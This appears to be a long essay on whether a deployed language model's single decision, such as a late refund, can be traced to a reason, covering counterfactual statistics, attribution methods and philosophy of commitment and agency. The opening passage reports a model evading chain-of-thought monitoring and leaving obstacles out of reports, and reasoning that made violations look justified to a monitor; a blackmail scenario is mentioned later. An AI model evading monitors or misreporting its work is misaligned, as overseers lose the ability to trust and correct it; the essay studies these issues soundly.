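Changes in design could make this question more pressing. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes each token. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were alarmed, less because of Astra itself than because other companies might take the technique further, until people could not follow models' reasoning steps at all.

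In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The blogger thezvi quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

A simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, described in the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), gives a reason not to take written reasoning at face value. GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour for violations. It missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's report does not explain the difference or say how many records the comparison included, and Exame mentions other experiments in which reading the reasoning helped a monitor to catch problems.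 One possibility is that the reasoning made the violations look justified. In the same way, a manager who audited refunds by reading the model's reasoning could find the paragraph about the hospital sensible and approve a refund that broke the shop's rules.

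## What would it take to attribute one answer of a deployed model to a reason?

Suppose the manager wants to know whether the model granted one particular late refund in the shop's records because of the hospital stay. The written reasoning is not enough to settle this. Experiments show that mentioning the stay raises the refund rate from 20 to 70 per cent, but that is how the model treats such requests in general, and it might have granted this refund anyway. Doctors have the same problem when they know that smoking causes lung cancer and want to know whether it caused a particular patient's.

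### How firm the general claim is

A choice rate from 100 runs is an estimate, and another 100 runs would give a slightly different figure. If *p* and *q* are the rates for two versions of the message, and the experimenter runs each version *n* times, the usual 95 per cent interval for the difference is:

(*p* − *q*) ± 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* )

With rates of 0.7 and 0.2 and 100 runs of each version, the difference is 50 percentage points and the interval runs from about 38 to 62. The table shows how the interval narrows with more runs if the rates stay the same.

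| Runs of each version | Hospital stay deleted (70% against 20%) | Irrelevant detail replaced (70% against 68%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28 to 72 points | −21 to 25 points |
| 100 | 38 to 62 points | −11 to 15 points |
| 1,000 | 46 to 54 points | −2 to 6 points |

The effect of the hospital stay is clear even with 30 runs. The control is less conclusive, because 100 runs are too few to rule out that swapping the blue box for a green bag lowers the customer's chance of a favourable answer by 10 percentage points. To estimate that effect to within 3 percentage points, the experimenter would need about 1,800 runs of each version.

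Karvonen and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty when they labelled the results of their prompt edits, most of which they measured over 30 responses. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour only if the rate moved by at least 50 points, and as not changing it only if the rate moved by 15 or less. The hospital stay would only just count as changing the behaviour.

Many audits use far fewer runs. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) studied audits of which brands models recommend, and some of those audits asked each question only five times. In his simulations of an audit with one model and one prompt, five runs per version detected a large effect less than a fifth of the time, and reliable detection took 15 to 25 runs per version. These figures need some caution because they concern counts of brands, not yes-or-no decisions. Żatuchin also has ties to a company that sells such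 audits, and he withdrew several results from the paper's first version because they came from synthetic data.

### From a rate to a single refund

In 2000, Jin Tian and Judea Pearl defined the probability of necessity, which applies to single cases. It is, for example, the probability that a smoker with cancer would not have developed it if they had not smoked. For a customer who mentioned a hospital stay and got a refund, it is the probability that the model would have refused the refund if the message had not mentioned the stay.

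To see what the choice rates say about it, imagine that each of the 100 original runs has a twin that differs only in lacking the hospital stay. Twenty of the twins end in a refund, but nobody can observe which ones. At one extreme, all 20 are twins of runs that ended in a refund. The model would then have granted 20 of the 70 refunds anyway, and the other 50, or 71 per cent, depended on the stay. At the other extreme, all 20 are twins of the 30 refusals, and every one of the 70 refunds depended on the stay. In general:

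max(0, *p* − *q*) / *p* ≤ PN ≤ min(*p*, 1 − *q*) / *p*

Here PN is the probability of necessity, *p* is the refund rate with the hospital stay and *q* is the rate without it. If *p* is 0.7 and *q* is 0.2, PN is between 71 and 100 per cent.

These bounds assume that the rates come from an experiment in which the presence of the hospital stay is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome, a condition known as exogeneity. The shop's records would not be suitable, because customers who mention a hospital stay may also write longer and politer messages. The bounds also assume that the edit removes the stay and nothing else of importance, which the control tests check, and that the rates are those of the system that produced the refund. They treat the rates as exact, but with 100 runs of each version, sampling error alone could put the lower bound anywhere from about 57 to 81 per cent.

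More runs would not narrow the range of 71 to 100 per cent, because the range comes from not knowing how the runs pair up with their twins. *WorldKernel* (2026) illustrates this with two imaginary treatments that have the same success rates, 0.7 with treatment and 0.5 without. The first treatment never does harm, and its probability of necessity is 0.286. With the second, a person's outcome with treatment is independent of their outcome without it, and the probability is 0.5. The language model Claude was given the full tables of rates and answered 0.40 all five times, which matches neither value.

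An experimenter can get a narrower answer by assuming more. Tian and Pearl considered monotonicity, which here means that mentioning the hospital stay never turns a refund into a refusal. The probability of necessity is then exactly 71 per cent. But a model might sometimes treat a sad story as made up and refuse because of it. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, propose assumptions for systems whose outcomes depend partly on chance. One is that mentioning the stay never lowers the *probability* of a refund, whatever the hidden factors, although chance may still produce a refusal. Another possible assumption is that there are no hidden factors, only chance, so a run and its twin are independent. Their formulas give the following results for the refund case.

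| Assumption | Probability that a refund depended on the hospital stay |
|---|---|
| None about how runs and twins pair up | 71 to 100% |
| The stay never turns a refund into a refusal | 71% |
| The stay never lowers the probability of a refund | 71 to 89% |
| Run and twin are independent | 80% |

The manager could therefore say that the refund probably depended on the hospital stay. This is a weaker claim than saying the stay was the model's reason, because the figures would be the same if the stay had led to the refund only by making the model's prose warmer.

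The hospital stay may also have been the reason for a refund even if the probability of necessity is low. In the earlier example of the customer who had also shopped at the store for twenty years, the refund rate was 75 per cent with both facts and 65 per cent without the hospital stay. The probability that a given refund depended on the stay is therefore between 13 and 47 per cent. But the model might have granted many of those refunds because of the illness, even if it would have granted them for the twenty years of custom had there been no hospital stay.

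### Replaying the same draw

A computer can, in principle, produce the twin that nobody can observe in a patient. The outcome of a run depends on the prompt and the random numbers, so an engineer who recorded the numbers could delete the hospital stay and reuse them. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this with a sampling method known as the Gumbel-max trick. For every token *i*, the program adds a random number *g*ᵢ to the network's score *z*ᵢ, and it picks the token with the highest total:

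chosen token = the *i* with the largest *z*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ

If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, this rule picks each token with the same probability as softmax at a temperature of 1. To replay a draw, the program computes new scores for the edited prompt and adds the old random numbers to them.

Suppose the model decides with a single token. With the hospital stay, "Yes" scores 0.85 more than "No", and without it 1.39 less. If the random numbers add 0.5 more to "No" than to "Yes", "Yes" wins by 0.35 with the stay and loses without it, so the refund depended on the stay. If they add 2 more to "Yes", "Yes" wins in both cases, so the model would have granted the refund without the stay. Any random numbers that produce a "Yes" without the stay also produce one with it. In this two-token case, the Gumbel-max trick therefore guarantees monotonicity, and exactly 71 per cent of refunds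 depend on the stay.

If nobody recorded the random numbers used to generate an answer, its text still narrows down what they could have been. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) infer plausible values from the text and use them to generate a counterfactual version of the answer. Since many sets of numbers fit the same text, the result is a range of possible counterfactual versions.

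But the answer depends on how the program turns random numbers into tokens. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) describes another standard method, in which the program keeps the tokens in a fixed order, draws a number between 0 and 1, and goes down the list, adding up the probabilities, until it picks the token that brings the total above that number. Suppose "Yes" comes first and the number is 0.1. The probability of "Yes" is 0.7 with the hospital stay and 0.2 without it. Both are above 0.1, so the model outputs "Yes" in either case, and the customer would have got her refund without mentioning the hospital stay.

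Now suppose the program lists the most probable token first. With the hospital stay, "Yes" still comes first, and a draw of 0.1 still produces a refund. Without the stay, "No" has a probability of 80 per cent and comes first, so the same draw produces a refusal. The refund now does depend on the stay. In 100 runs with the stay, the model grants 70 refunds under this second program, and all of them depend on the stay. In another 20 of those runs, it refuses a refund that it would have granted without the stay. The two programs give identical refund rates, so no customer could tell them apart.

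Beckers concludes that such details are not part of the model as people intend it, which is a set of probabilities that some sampler or other implements. He recommends the much simpler method of running the edited prompt afresh. The original run then gives no information about the twin beyond the choice rate without the stay, and the probability of necessity is 80 per cent. He also argues that the Gumbel-max method favours counterfactual answers close to the original. This is useful for some purposes, such as comparing two models with fewer samples, but a drawback for explanation, where the aim is to find small prompt changes that produce a very different answer.

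Beckers's argument is persuasive about reasons. The order in which a program lists its tokens is not a consideration anyone could act on, so whether the illness was the reason for a refund should not depend on that order. An engineer who replays the recorded draw through the actual sampler learns a true fact about the machine, but that fact could change if someone rewrote a few lines of code unrelated to refunds.

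### From tokens to the meaning of actions

Another difficulty is that real answers are hundreds of tokens long. Once the edited prompt changes one word of the answer, every later random number applies to a different sentence. Reusing the same random numbers also makes the original tokens more likely to recur, even where they now mean something else.

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, give the example of an adventure game in which a model meets a bear in the woods. Option 1 is to face the bear, option 2 is to hide and option 3 is to run away. The model picks option 2. The counterfactual question is what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. A token-level replay makes "2" more likely because the model picked "2" before, and so predicts that a model that hid from the bear would face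 the lion.

Their method compares actions by their meaning, using an abstraction that someone chooses beforehand, here whether an action is courageous. It first infers which values of the hidden random factors would fit a cautious choice in the woods. It then uses those values to estimate how likely a cautious choice is in the jungle. Finally, it divides that probability between the cautious actions, options 1 and 3, according to how often the model would pick each in the jungle anyway. The method requires only samples from the model, not access to its workings.

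Pona and colleagues tested it on small models. In one experiment, they altered GPT2-XL's internal state to make it write about women instead of men, then had it continue short biographies. The most probable profession differed from the original in 40 per cent of cases with the token-level method and 4 per cent with the new method. When Llama-3.2-1B continued Reddit comments after a one-word change, the emotion expressed differed in 37 per cent of cases with the token-level method and 5 per cent with the new one.

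These results show that the method preserves the meaning it is designed to preserve, but not that it correctly predicts what the model would have written, which nobody can observe. The method also still has to assume how chance links the two situations, though at the level of courage instead of tokens.

The choice of abstraction matters too. For the refund request, the obvious abstraction is whether the model grants the refund. If it did, the method would make a refund in the version without the hospital stay more likely than the 20 per cent that fresh runs give. Fewer refunds would then appear to depend on the stay, simply because the method favours the same outcome. An abstraction such as "lenient or strict" might carry over how lenient the model was without carrying over the result, but someone would have to decide whether turning down a customer with no excuse counts as strict.

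### Tracing an act to sentences in its context

The customer-service model in the refund case reads one message and answers it. Other deployed models work through dozens of steps, consulting memories, files and tools, so an investigator may not know which consideration to test. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to search for it in *The Why Behind the Action*. In one of their examples, a customer-service agent receives a question about a late delivery and issues a refund nobody asked for. Nothing has failed, so a search for errors would not explain the refund. Their method traces it to a stored memory of earlier refunds that had earned high scores.

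It begins by dividing the history into components, such as a user's message or a tool's output. It reveals them to the model one at a time and records the log-probability of the act that the model eventually took. A component that raises this sharply is a likely influence. The method then scores each sentence *s* in that component by adding two quantities:

Drop = log *P*(act | context) − log *P*(act | context without *s*)

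Hold = log *P*(act | *s* alone) − log *P*(act | context)

Drop is high if the act becomes much less likely without the sentence, and Hold is high if the sentence on its own makes the act likely. In the refund case, the sentence about the hospital would have a Drop of log 0.7 − log 0.2, or 1.25. This is equivalent to the lower bound on the probability of necessity, since 1 − exp(−1.25) is 71 per cent. Hold could help when either of two reasons would be enough on its own to make the act likely.

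In one test, the model acted as a family's financial adviser with instructions to be extremely frugal. The user reported that an expensive gaming laptop, bought against its advice, had helped them earn $800. When the user later asked about a $1,000 ergonomic chair, the model recommended it, and the sentence about the $800 received the highest score. The $800 plausibly influenced the recommendation, but it is arguably a bad reason for it, since earning money with a laptop is little evidence that a chair is worth buying.

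Qian and colleagues tried the method with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on eight histories they had constructed. Five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each act, and the researchers kept only those that all five had marked. The method's top-scoring sentence was one of these sentences 94 per cent of the time.

This shows that the method's scores match people's judgements about which sentences look influential. Nisbett and Wilson's participants agreed with outsiders about what had influenced them, but both groups were often wrong. Keeping only the unanimous choices also favours obvious influences, whereas an investigator most needs help with surprising ones. A better check would be to delete the top-scoring sentence and run the model many times to see whether it still recommends the chair, then do the same with a low-scoring sentence of similar length.

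The scores also depend on the exact wording of the act. If the model writes "I'm sorry to hear about your hospital stay, so I've refunded you", deleting the stay from the customer's message will make that sentence very improbable, even if the model would still have granted the refund with different wording. Qian and colleagues suggest scoring similarity of meaning instead, but leave this for future work.

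### What deployment takes away

So far the investigator has had a fixed model to experiment on. A deployed model presents several obstacles, which weaken different parts of the inference.

Customers usually can't see the system prompt. They can still find out whether the hospital stay affects the outcome by changing their message, because the system prompt stays the same. But they can't tell whether the system prompt contains a rule about illness, so they can't show that the choice was volitional.

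If the company withholds the chain of thought or provides only a summary, an outsider also can't see what the model considered in this run, or resample the reasoning to find the point at which the model settled on its choice. If the summary mentions the hospital, that is another stated reason that has to be checked. This doesn't affect the general claim, which depends only on prompts and outcomes.

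Nobody can replay the original draw without control over the seed and the sampler. Beckers points out that this rules out the Gumbel-based methods for the most popular commercial models. Losing the replay matters less than it seems, because a replay partly reflects how the program orders its tokens. The bounds on the probability of necessity are still available.

Even an engineer who has the seed may fail to reproduce an answer. Żatuchin cites research showing that models' outputs vary even at a temperature of zero, because of rounding, differences between machines and the processing of many users' requests together. If such differences changed only one token in a thousand, a 500-token answer would still have about a 39 per cent chance of diverging somewhere, and the rest of the text could then differ too. This makes exact replays unreliable but does little harm to comparisons of choice rates,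 provided it affects both versions of the message alike.

Updates are more damaging. Żatuchin notes that providers can change request routing, safety filters or numerical precision without changing the model's version name. If an investigator tests the original message on Monday and the edited one on Friday, an update on Wednesday could account for the whole difference. Alternating the two messages prevents this, and comparing early runs with late ones may reveal a change. Neither precaution helps with a refund granted last March, because the investigator can measure only how today's system responds to the mention of the hospital stay and must assume that the system in March responded the same way.

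Long histories raise another problem, because the fact being tested can appear in several places. Suppose the customer mentions her hospital stay in her first message, the model expresses sympathy in its reply, and a note about her illness goes into her file. If the investigator deletes the stay only from the first message, the model may still act on the other two mentions. If the investigator deletes it everywhere, the model's reply still expresses sympathy, but nothing in the conversation explains why. The investigator could instead restart from the edited first message, but then someone has to write what the customer would have said next, and the stock levels and order records that the model consulted may have changed. The result would be better evidence of how such conversations tend to go than of what happened in this one.

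### What a customer, an auditor and the developer could each claim

A customer generally has one answer and one stated reason. She can't easily repeat the request, because the shop's records will show that she has already received her refund. She could ask the underlying model the same question through a public chatbot, but that would test a system without the shop's instructions and tools.

A consumer group with several volunteers might do better. Suppose they sent the message 20 times mentioning the hospital stay and 20 times without it, and received 14 and 4 refunds. The difference would be 50 percentage points, with an interval from about 23 to 77. They could fairly say that the service, as it ran that week, granted refunds more readily to people who mentioned a hospital stay. They could say much less about any single refund, because with so few runs the lower bound on the probability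 of necessity could be as low as 28 per cent.

An auditor with legal or contractual access could ask for a frozen copy of the system, its instructions, its settings and the log of the disputed conversation. Cost need not be an obstacle, since Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a full investigation, with 5 to 15 different edits, costs roughly $1 to $2. The auditor could run all five tests, add the other reasons in the customer's message one at a time, and read the system prompt to check that it left the choice open.

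If the results matched the invented figures, the auditor could claim that the model responds to hospital stays as expected if they count as reasons for leniency. The auditor could add that this refund more likely than not depended on the stay, since even the cautious estimate of the lower bound, 57 per cent, is above one half. Many civil courts use "more likely than not" as their standard of proof. The claim about this refund would hold only if the frozen copy matched the system that granted it and nothing else in the log marked the run as unusual.

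The developer could go further because it has the network itself, the probability of every token and perhaps the recorded random numbers. It could restart the disputed run after each sentence of the model's reasoning to find where a refund became likely. It could then repeat the analysis without the hospital stay, and alter the network's activations to test whether the stay affected the answer through the model's assessment of the excuse or through its apologetic tone. At most, it could conclude that in this run the stay raised the probability of a refund by a certain amount and by an identified route, and that without the stay, the same random numbers and sampler would have produced a refusal. To reach that conclusion, the developer must have saved the exact model, the full context and the random numbers when the customer wrote in. If it kept only the text of the conversation, it has to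 estimate choice rates, as the auditor does.

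## Does giving reasons make a model the author of its choices?

Suppose the model tells the customer, "I've refunded you because you were in hospital when the deadline passed." She tells a friend who was in hospital the same week, and the friend asks for a late refund too. If the model refuses, both women will feel that something has gone wrong, even if a developer can prove that the hospital stay caused the first refund. The model gave a reason and then didn't stand by it. When people call someone the author of a choice, they usually mean that the person stands by it and will answer for it, not just that a reason caused it.

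### Giving a reason as making a commitment

The American philosopher Robert Brandom developed an account of reasons along these lines in *Making It Explicit* (1994). Muhammad explains the account and applies it to a language model in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*. According to Brandom, people who assert something commit themselves to it, much as they take on obligations by signing a contract. Others can then work out what follows from the claim and press the speaker to accept those consequences or withdraw the claim. A speaker can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it, for example if they can't answer an objection. Brandom compares conversation to a game in which the players keep score of one another's commitments and entitlements.

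On this account, a claim gets its meaning from which other claims follow from it, which would justify it and which it rules out. These links depend on context. "It's red" is a reason to think a raspberry is ripe, but a reason to think a blackberry isn't. Speakers also commit themselves to consequences they haven't noticed, so they can't escape an awkward implication by saying they never mentioned it.

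A model that cites the hospital stay implies that being too ill to meet a deadline counts in favour of leniency. If it is committed to this, it should count a similar stay in the friend's favour, and probably also a week spent at the bedside of a sick child. It can still refuse the friend a refund if it can point to a difference, such as that she left hospital three weeks before the deadline or has already had six late refunds. But if it tells her that no excuse can justify a late refund, it contradicts the reason it gave the first customer. It must then withdraw one of the two statements and stop relying on it.

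The original 100 runs seem to fail this standard, since 70 grant the refund and 30 refuse it on the same facts. However, no run has access to any other, so it isn't clear that a single speaker has contradicted itself. The 100 answers may be more like those of 100 clerks who took the same training course.

### Sticking to a reason and giving it up

The test is easier to interpret within one conversation. A committed speaker gives way to good objections more often than to bad ones, so people who never change their minds don't meet Brandom's standard, and neither do people who give way to every objection.

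Suppose an experimenter takes 100 runs in which the model grants the refund because of the hospital stay, and adds a challenge from a colleague. In one version, the colleague produces a discharge letter dated three weeks before the deadline. In another, the colleague only says, "Are you sure? I don't think illness matters." If the model reversed its decision in 80 of the 100 conversations with the letter and 60 of the 100 with the unsupported doubt (these figures are also invented), the letter would have added only 20 reversals, and the model would be less responsive to evidence than the 80 reversals alone suggest. The experimenter should then introduce another customer who really was too ill to meet the deadline, because the letter discredits the first customer's excuse but gives the model no reason to abandon the principle that illness counts.

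Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 contain parts of this test, although the researchers were asking other questions. In Tafveez's safety scenarios, models justified their decisions by expected value, which commits them to taking a higher probability of a problem seriously. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually mentioned the higher probability and kept its decision. An unchanged decision isn't necessarily a contradiction, because a greater risk can still be worth taking, but a model that has justified its decision by expected value should explain why it is.

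Priorities can also change between settings. The models that Abels and colleagues studied gave far less weight to a partner's earnings in games than in short tests. The researchers inferred these priorities from the models' choices, so the change doesn't show a model contradicting a principle it had stated. But it does suggest that a principle a model states in one setting may be a poor guide to what it does in another.

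The evidence on whether models give up a position when challenged is mixed. The model in Okcu and colleagues' maze often abandoned its position after a bare assertion, whereas the models in Macar and colleagues' blackmail scenario usually carried on despite ethical objections. But both teams inserted these challenges into the model's own reasoning, and a model might respond differently to a challenge from someone else.

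### One answer from Claude under challenge

Muhammad closely examined a single exchange from November 2025, in which he asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude answered that adults should generally be free to choose their relationships, that AI companions can give isolated people "genuine comfort", and that governments should address the risks through regulation instead of a ban.

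He then asked Claude to reconsider, using stronger terms including "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude accepted that these concerns were serious but kept its conclusion, noting that governments regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. Muhammad finds this reply inadequate because, if companies deliberately exploit lonely people, those people's choices are less free than Claude's first answer assumed. He also thinks the comparison with dating apps needs an argument for why such exploitation calls for regulation rather than a ban.

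Finally, Muhammad told Claude to assume that long-term studies showed that AI companions make people more withdrawn and harm their mental health. Claude agreed that this would conflict with its earlier claims and make prohibition "more defensible", but it never said that its claim about comfort had been false. Muhammad concludes that Claude described how a rational agent would revise its commitments but did not fully revise its own.

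This seems a little harsh. Muhammad had only asked Claude to imagine the studies, and a careful person would also answer such a request with "if the data showed". Claude had said that companions *can* give comfort, which could be true of some users even if they harm people on average, so Claude may have had nothing to withdraw. A better test would present a real conflict and then, later in the conversation, ask the model to write a leaflet about AI companions. If the leaflet still relied on the claim the model had agreed to give up, the model would have withdrawn it only in words.

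Muhammad also considers the objection that many people would have hedged as Claude did. He replies that human lapses happen within a practice that can correct them. Other people remember what someone said, hold them to it, and expect a change of mind to last. Brandom himself denied that any pattern of behaviour by a single individual could be enough.

Fenoglio (2026) takes this thought further in *Asymmetric Communication*. He argues that undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in a practice of mutual assessment, where others can challenge and sanction the speaker, who bears the consequences of losing an entitlement. "No behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion," he writes. If he is right, passing all the tests above would not show that a model was committed to anything.

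But if commitment depends on a position, future institutions might give a model that position, a possibility Fenoglio leaves open. Suppose the shop kept a file of the model's decisions and reasons, gave the model the relevant ones with every new request, and let customers appeal by citing them. The model would then have to follow its precedents or explain why a case was different, much as a judge does. The friend could point to the first refund and demand an answer. It is less clear that the *model* would be answerable to her, because if she won, the shop would pay and the model would lose nothing that it evidently cares about.

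### Keshet's argument from commitment

For Keshet, who also argued that sampling is not choosing, the obstacle lies in the models themselves. His argument runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that responsibility requires.
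4. Language models lack both of these capacities, and so lack free will in the relevant sense.
5. Therefore, language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

The first premise distinguishes actions from mere events. We can blame a person for deceiving someone because the deception expresses a stance that the person can defend or disown. We don't blame a person for harm they cause during an epileptic seizure.

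The second premise concerns what it takes to have a stance. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, so Keshet calls its intentionality derived. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard can be mistaken, because the thought means something to them, which Keshet calls intrinsic intentionality. Self-attributed action means treating one's acts as one's own. To commit themselves to a promise, people must understand what they have promised and see breaking it as their own failure. The third premise identifies free will with this kind of agency.

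Most of the dispute is over the fourth premise. Keshet argues that training rewards models for capturing statistical regularities in text, not for grasping what the text means. A model trained only on text learns how tokens relate to each other, but nothing connects them to the world. He thinks adding images and sound doesn't help enough, because models that receive them still tend to rely too heavily on text. He adds that a model has no unified perspective from which to endorse or disown its answers. For example, it may say that people should keep their promises and later justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two answers.

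Parts of this case are weak. Keshet says that models don't sample during training, but developers now commonly have models generate answers and reward the good ones. More importantly, what a process was rewarded for doesn't settle what it does. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people can grasp arithmetic. An experimenter can also test the example about promises by showing the model both answers. If the model withdraws one and stops relying on it, it has reconciled them, at least outwardly.

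Keshet replies to three philosophical objections. One of them draws on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the view that we can properly attribute beliefs and desires to a system if doing so helps us predict it. Keshet answers that usefulness in prediction doesn't make the supposed beliefs meaningful to the system itself. This reply is effective against anyone who concludes that a model is responsible for what it wants just because it is useful to describe the model as wanting things.

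Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. On this view, a machine could have beliefs if its internal states played the right roles. Keshet answers that matching people's inputs and outputs wouldn't show that the machine's states meant anything to it. But functionalists usually also require the right organisation between input and output, and many of them think that a state has meaning by virtue of its role in that organisation. Anyone who says that a model might have the organisation but lack the meaning is assuming that this view is wrong.

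The third objection comes from compatibilists, who think free will can exist even if earlier causes determine every action. Keshet agrees that it can, but replies that models would fail the compatibilists' test too, because "statistical correlations" rather than reasons control what models do.

The argument makes two claims about models. The first is that they don't respond to reasons, which experimenters can test in the refund case by removing the hospital stay, replacing it with another excuse or adding a fact that cancels its force. The second is that a model's states mean nothing to it. This may be true, but as Keshet presents it, the claim has no consequences for behaviour, so refund experiments can't test it. If a model passed every test, he could still say that it was like a very elaborate thermometer.

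### Correlation and control by reasons

The contrast between correlation and control by reasons is also less sharp than Keshet's argument requires. Suppose the shop trains a model on old refund records. Customers who had been ill often got refunds. So did customers who wrote before noon, because a lenient clerk worked in the mornings. The model learns both patterns from correlations in the records, but only illness is a reason for leniency.

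An experimenter could test how each pattern affects the model's choices. If the model still favours people who write in the morning after learning that the lenient clerk has retired, a correlation is controlling its choices rather than a reason. With illness, it might instead ignore a hospital stay that ended weeks before the deadline and extend its leniency to a customer cut off by a landslide. "Statistical correlation" would then describe how the model acquired the pattern and "control by reasons" how the pattern works, so both descriptions could be true. Similarly, a doctor who has learned from hundreds of patients that a certain rash often means measles has learned a correlation, and the rash is still her reason for the diagnosis.

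Keshet could reply that the model merely behaves in accordance with reasons, without recognising them *as* reasons. This is a serious point, but it no longer depends on statistics and instead returns to the claim that the model's states mean nothing to it.

### Does a model treat its choices as its own?

Self-attributed action seems easier to study, because people behave differently when they regard an act as their own. In a classic type of experiment, people write an essay defending a view they don't hold, and their opinions then shift towards that view. The shift tends to be larger if they believe they were free to refuse. Psychologists often attribute the shift to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's attitudes. They think this discomfort is greater for people who feel responsible for the act.

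For *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran two preregistered studies in which they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin and then measured its attitude to him. The attitude moved in the direction of the essay, and much further when the prompt gave the model an apparent choice of which essay to write. They report in the preprint that the effects were significantly larger than those usually found in people. They suggest that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of human selfhood, but add that nobody yet knows how closely the process resembles attitude change in people.

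A simpler explanation is that the essay remained in the model's context window, the text it processes when it writes, and influenced its later answers. Lehr and colleagues rejected this because they thought such an effect would not depend on whether the model had a choice. In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) object that everything in the prompt affects the model through the context window, including a sentence that offers a choice, so the context window isn't a rival explanation.

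Such a sentence could matter even if the model has no sense of self. A favourable essay is better evidence of its author's opinion if the author was free to write a critical one, so a model that continued the text as that author would probably rate Putin more highly. To test this, an experimenter could tell the model that another writer had produced the essay, with or without a choice, and ask it to estimate that writer's opinion. If the estimates shifted as much as GPT-4o's own ratings, the shift in its ratings could be explained without supposing that the model treated the essay as its own act. This wouldn't clearly separate models from people, because the psychologist Daryl Bem explained the human results in a similar way. He argued that people often infer their own attitudes from what they have done.

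Even if GPT-4o did treat the essay as its own, it would not have changed its attitude for a good reason. A writer learns nothing new about Putin from being free to choose an essay. By Brandom's standard, people should revise their commitments when they meet evidence or a conflict, so a shift that grows with a feeling of ownership is closer to self-justification. If the customer-service model became more lenient towards the next customer only because it had "freely" granted the last refund, its decisions might look principled when they were not.

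### Agency without consciousness

Other writers think that models, or machines like them, could be agents without meeting Keshet's demands. Porter's *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) draws on Dennett to define free will by what a system can do. The system must weigh its options, keep its decisions in line with its values, and revise those decisions when it gets new information or discovers inconsistencies. It must also experience cognitive dissonance when its decisions conflict with its values.

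Porter tested ChatGPT-4, o1-preview and two Claude models at a temperature of zero, to remove chance from their decisions. In the scenario, a self-driving car had to sacrifice either its passenger or two pedestrians, and the model gave each option a value between −100 and +100 before choosing. Porter then made the passenger the model's own mother and gradually added pedestrians to see when the model would change its decision. Porter reports that the models deliberated rationally and adjusted their choices in response to new information and inconsistencies in their answers, and takes this as evidence of a degree of free will.

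The results are relevant to Keshet's claim that models are not responsive to reasons, because the number of people who would die is clearly a reason. But the mother is an odd choice, because a language model has no mother, and a model that protects her is working out what someone in that position would do. Porter also prompted the models to look for inconsistencies, which encourages them to revise their answers whether or not they need to. A control would be to give the models two decisions that were already consistent and ask them the same question. Porter's definition of dissonance also includes discomfort, but a changed answer is very weak evidence that a system feels anything.

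In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) asks whether a machine without any experiences could in principle have four capacities that moral agency requires: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. Semler argues that intentional action requires beliefs and desires, but that these need not involve any feeling. For example, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and uses the belief when she packs her passport for Zurich, although believing it doesn't feel like anything.

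Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three parts. Suppose Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander, or a longer one that would hurt nobody. To be responsive, he must notice the injury, count it against the short route, and be able to change his decision because of it. Semler thinks an entity recognises the injury as a reason if it treats the injury as a reason when evaluating the options, and that this requires no experience. For moral understanding, Semler borrows a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, which includes explaining in one's own words why an act is wrong and reaching the right conclusion about a similar case. A model that understood why illness can excuse a late request should be able to explain this to a new clerk and judge an unfamiliar excuse.

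This challenges Keshet's idea of states that are meaningful for the system itself. If he means that the system must be conscious of their meaning, Semler's examples suggest that ordinary beliefs and intentions can function without that consciousness. If he means that the system must be able to use them in reasoning and correct them when they are wrong, experiments can help settle whether it can. If he means something else, he would have to say what. None of this implies that today's models are moral agents. Semler says that simple chatbots aren't, that building the four capacities into a machine will be difficult, and that the argument is partly speculative because no known entity has moral understanding without consciousness.

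Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, treat agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions: the capacities to represent the world, pursue goals, form expectations, make decisions, plan, learn and act without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner has some of these capacities. Chai and Railton say that a chatbot has no unified self, consciousness or emotion, so it can only simulate being supportive "in a shallow, behavioral way".

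Chai and Railton don't think an AI agent's lack of a unified mind rules out accountability, because companies have no unified mind either. A company can pursue goals, break rules, pay fines and go bankrupt, and the law holds it responsible whether or not it feels guilt. AI agents could in principle learn from penalties such as losing access to resources. For the near future, Chai and Railton place responsibility with whoever makes or uses the system. They also warn that it is hard to identify which AI agent did something, because developers keep updating and replacing the systems.

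A company can be bound by a commitment even though it has no inner life like a person's. But a company keeps records, has money to lose, and remains the same legal person when its staff change. A run of the customer-service model has none of these features. The comparison therefore supports treating the shop, more than the model, as the party that owes the friend an explanation.

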